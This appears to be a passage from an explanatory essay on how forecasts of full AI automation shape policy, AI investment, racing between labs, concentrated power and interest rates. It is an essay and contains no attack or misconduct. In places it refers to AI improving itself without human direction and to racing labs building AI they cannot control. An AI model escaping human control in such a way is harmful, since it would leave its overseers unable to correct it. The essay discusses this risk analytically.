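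Both proposals target AI that people might not be able to control. Sanders has also warned about job losses, and a pause would delay automation by more advanced systems. But employers could still replace people with the AI they already have, so neither ban would do much to protect workers whose jobs current models can do.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said he was worried that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. His concern depends on the automation of only one occupation, AI research, so the proposal would make sense even if jobs such as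 nursing and electrical work were not automated for another century.

These examples show that people with similar expectations about AI can want opposite things from government. Burnham wants to guarantee that people stay in charge, while the person Farrell spoke to saw no need for most officials. But protective measures are much slower. DOGE helped to cut about a quarter of a million jobs in a year without waiting for Congress, while the superintelligence bill has not become law and the Manchester Compact needs the agreement of many governments. The examples therefore don't show that the forecast does as much good as harm.

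### Investment and the race to build powerful AI

The forecast also affects how much AI companies can justify spending. A company that expects to replace workers can tell investors that its market is the world's wages, which Mechanize put at about $60 trillion a year, rather than what employers spend on software.

If a company spends $500 billion on data centres that last five years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year, it needs to earn about $132 billion a year after running costs. Suppose employers worldwide spend $1 trillion a year on software and $60 trillion on wages. Earning 13% of what they spend on software would be extraordinary for one new product, but the same amount is only about 0.2% of what they spend on wages. A reckless investment can therefore look modest to someone who expects AI to automate all work.

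The comparison does not account for competition, which would push the price of AI labour well below wages. Heavy spending also does not prove that investors expect full automation. AI that only made office workers more productive might earn $132 billion a year, and a company may build data centres because it fears losing customers to rivals that build them.

Fear of rivals is more dangerous when it affects safety. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit working on the risks of advanced AI, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

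Anthropic has long defended its work on powerful AI by arguing that the technology is coming regardless, so it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders than to leave the field to others. The same argument gives the company a reason to drop a promise to pause even if others don't, because less careful companies could carry on and overtake it.

Stronger belief in the forecast makes this dilemma worse. Suppose a company gives a probability *p* to AI powerful enough to dominate the industry arriving next year, and cares about harm to others as much as about its own losses. If that AI arrives after the company has paused alone, the company would lose 100 because a rival would get there first. Its pause would reduce the harm from accidents by only 10, because the rival would have been less careful. If all the companies had paused together, each would lose only 5, and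 the harm would fall by 60.

| Probability that powerful AI arrives | Expected value of pausing alone | Expected value of everyone pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9 | +5.5 |
| 50% | −45 | +27.5 |
| 90% | −81 | +49.5 |

As the probability rises, the company becomes less willing to pause alone and has more reason to support an enforceable agreement. In this example, belief in the forecast leads to a race only because the companies can't rely on each other to stop. Anthropic's defence is therefore a reasonable answer to the criticism that it should pause alone, but not to the criticism that each leading company gives the others a reason to hurry by continuing.

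The size of this effect is uncertain. Anthropic and its rivals would compete to sell better models even if nobody expected full automation. The statement's signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so their signatures aren't good evidence that they agree on what drives the race.

Racing to build powerful AI, unlike laying off workers early, does most of its harm if the forecast is right, because companies that hurry may then build something they can't control. If powerful AI is far away, they mostly waste their investors' money.

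### Concentrated power

A company could win the race safely and still end up with too much power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho argues that people worry too much about whether humans will control AI and too little about "who controls those who control the AI". Carvalho describes an unlikely but catastrophic outcome that could happen in three ways.

AI companies could take over much of the economy. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals would exempt them from ordinary rules, and the companies would use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics. Governments would then draw them into the security services, because AI matters for defence. A few giant organisations, part public and part private, could end up able to cripple a firm or a whole country by refusing it access to AI.

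Second, the powerful could stop needing everyone else. Throughout history, governments and owners of capital have depended on ordinary people to work and to fight. Carvalho notes that industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent revolutions. If AI and robots did all the work and fighting, elites would have less reason to pay for public schools and no reason to support a universal basic income. On a smaller scale, governments also depend on officials, who can refuse orders. This is one reason Schneier and Sanders worry about replacing them.

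Third, people could become less capable. If nobody can compete with AI, fewer people will bother to learn difficult skills, and beginners will have fewer skilled people to learn from. Human productivity would then fall, and AI would overtake people sooner than it would through its own progress alone.

Expecting AGI could start the first and third of these processes even if AGI never arrives. A government can exempt AI companies from rules because it hopes for growth, and the companies may keep their advantages after that hope fades. A student can give up on radiology because of a forecast. The second process requires working machines, because a ruler who only expects to have robot soldiers still needs human ones.

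Carvalho notes that the first process also depends on advanced AI staying expensive or hard to copy. If many companies could build similar systems cheaply, no small group could cut off access to them. He therefore sees competition policy as one of the most important safeguards, along with changes to political institutions. Both would be worth considering even if full automation never happened, because a few companies could dominate the market for much less capable AI.

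### Saving and interest rates before AI arrives

Forecasts of full automation can also affect the economy by changing how much ordinary people save. Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to take over human labour at some uncertain date. In the model, the income that workers used to earn then goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the AI arrives, so households have an extra reason to save beforehand.

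A simplified example shows how this could raise interest rates. Suppose that shares return 3% a year and that AI has a 5% chance of arriving next year. If it arrives, each dollar someone holds in shares also gives them a $2 claim on AI's earnings. On average, that claim adds 10 cents a year per dollar of shares (5% × $2), which raises the expected return to about 13%. If money they lend out doesn't give them a claim, they would want about 13% interest to lend it.

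In Maresca's main scenarios, households receive AI income in proportion to their wealth, so they compete for wealth. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The households are competing for shares of a fixed total, so if they all save more in proportion to their wealth, they give up some spending now but nobody's share grows.

Expecting full automation would raise interest rates before AI had replaced anyone, even if the forecast were wrong. A family with a mortgage would pay much more each month, and a government would pay more to borrow for retraining or income support. Wealthy households would also be able to save more than poor ones, so the expectation alone could increase inequality.

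The result depends on the assumption that people's wealth when full automation arrives determines how much they benefit. If people expected governments to tax AI's profits and share them equally, they would have much less reason to compete for wealth beforehand. Interest rates are therefore a rough test of whether savers believe both the forecast and this assumption. Rates of 4 or 5% would suggest that most people with money to lend either doubt the forecast or don't expect their savings to decide how they fare, though they would not show that the forecast is wrong.
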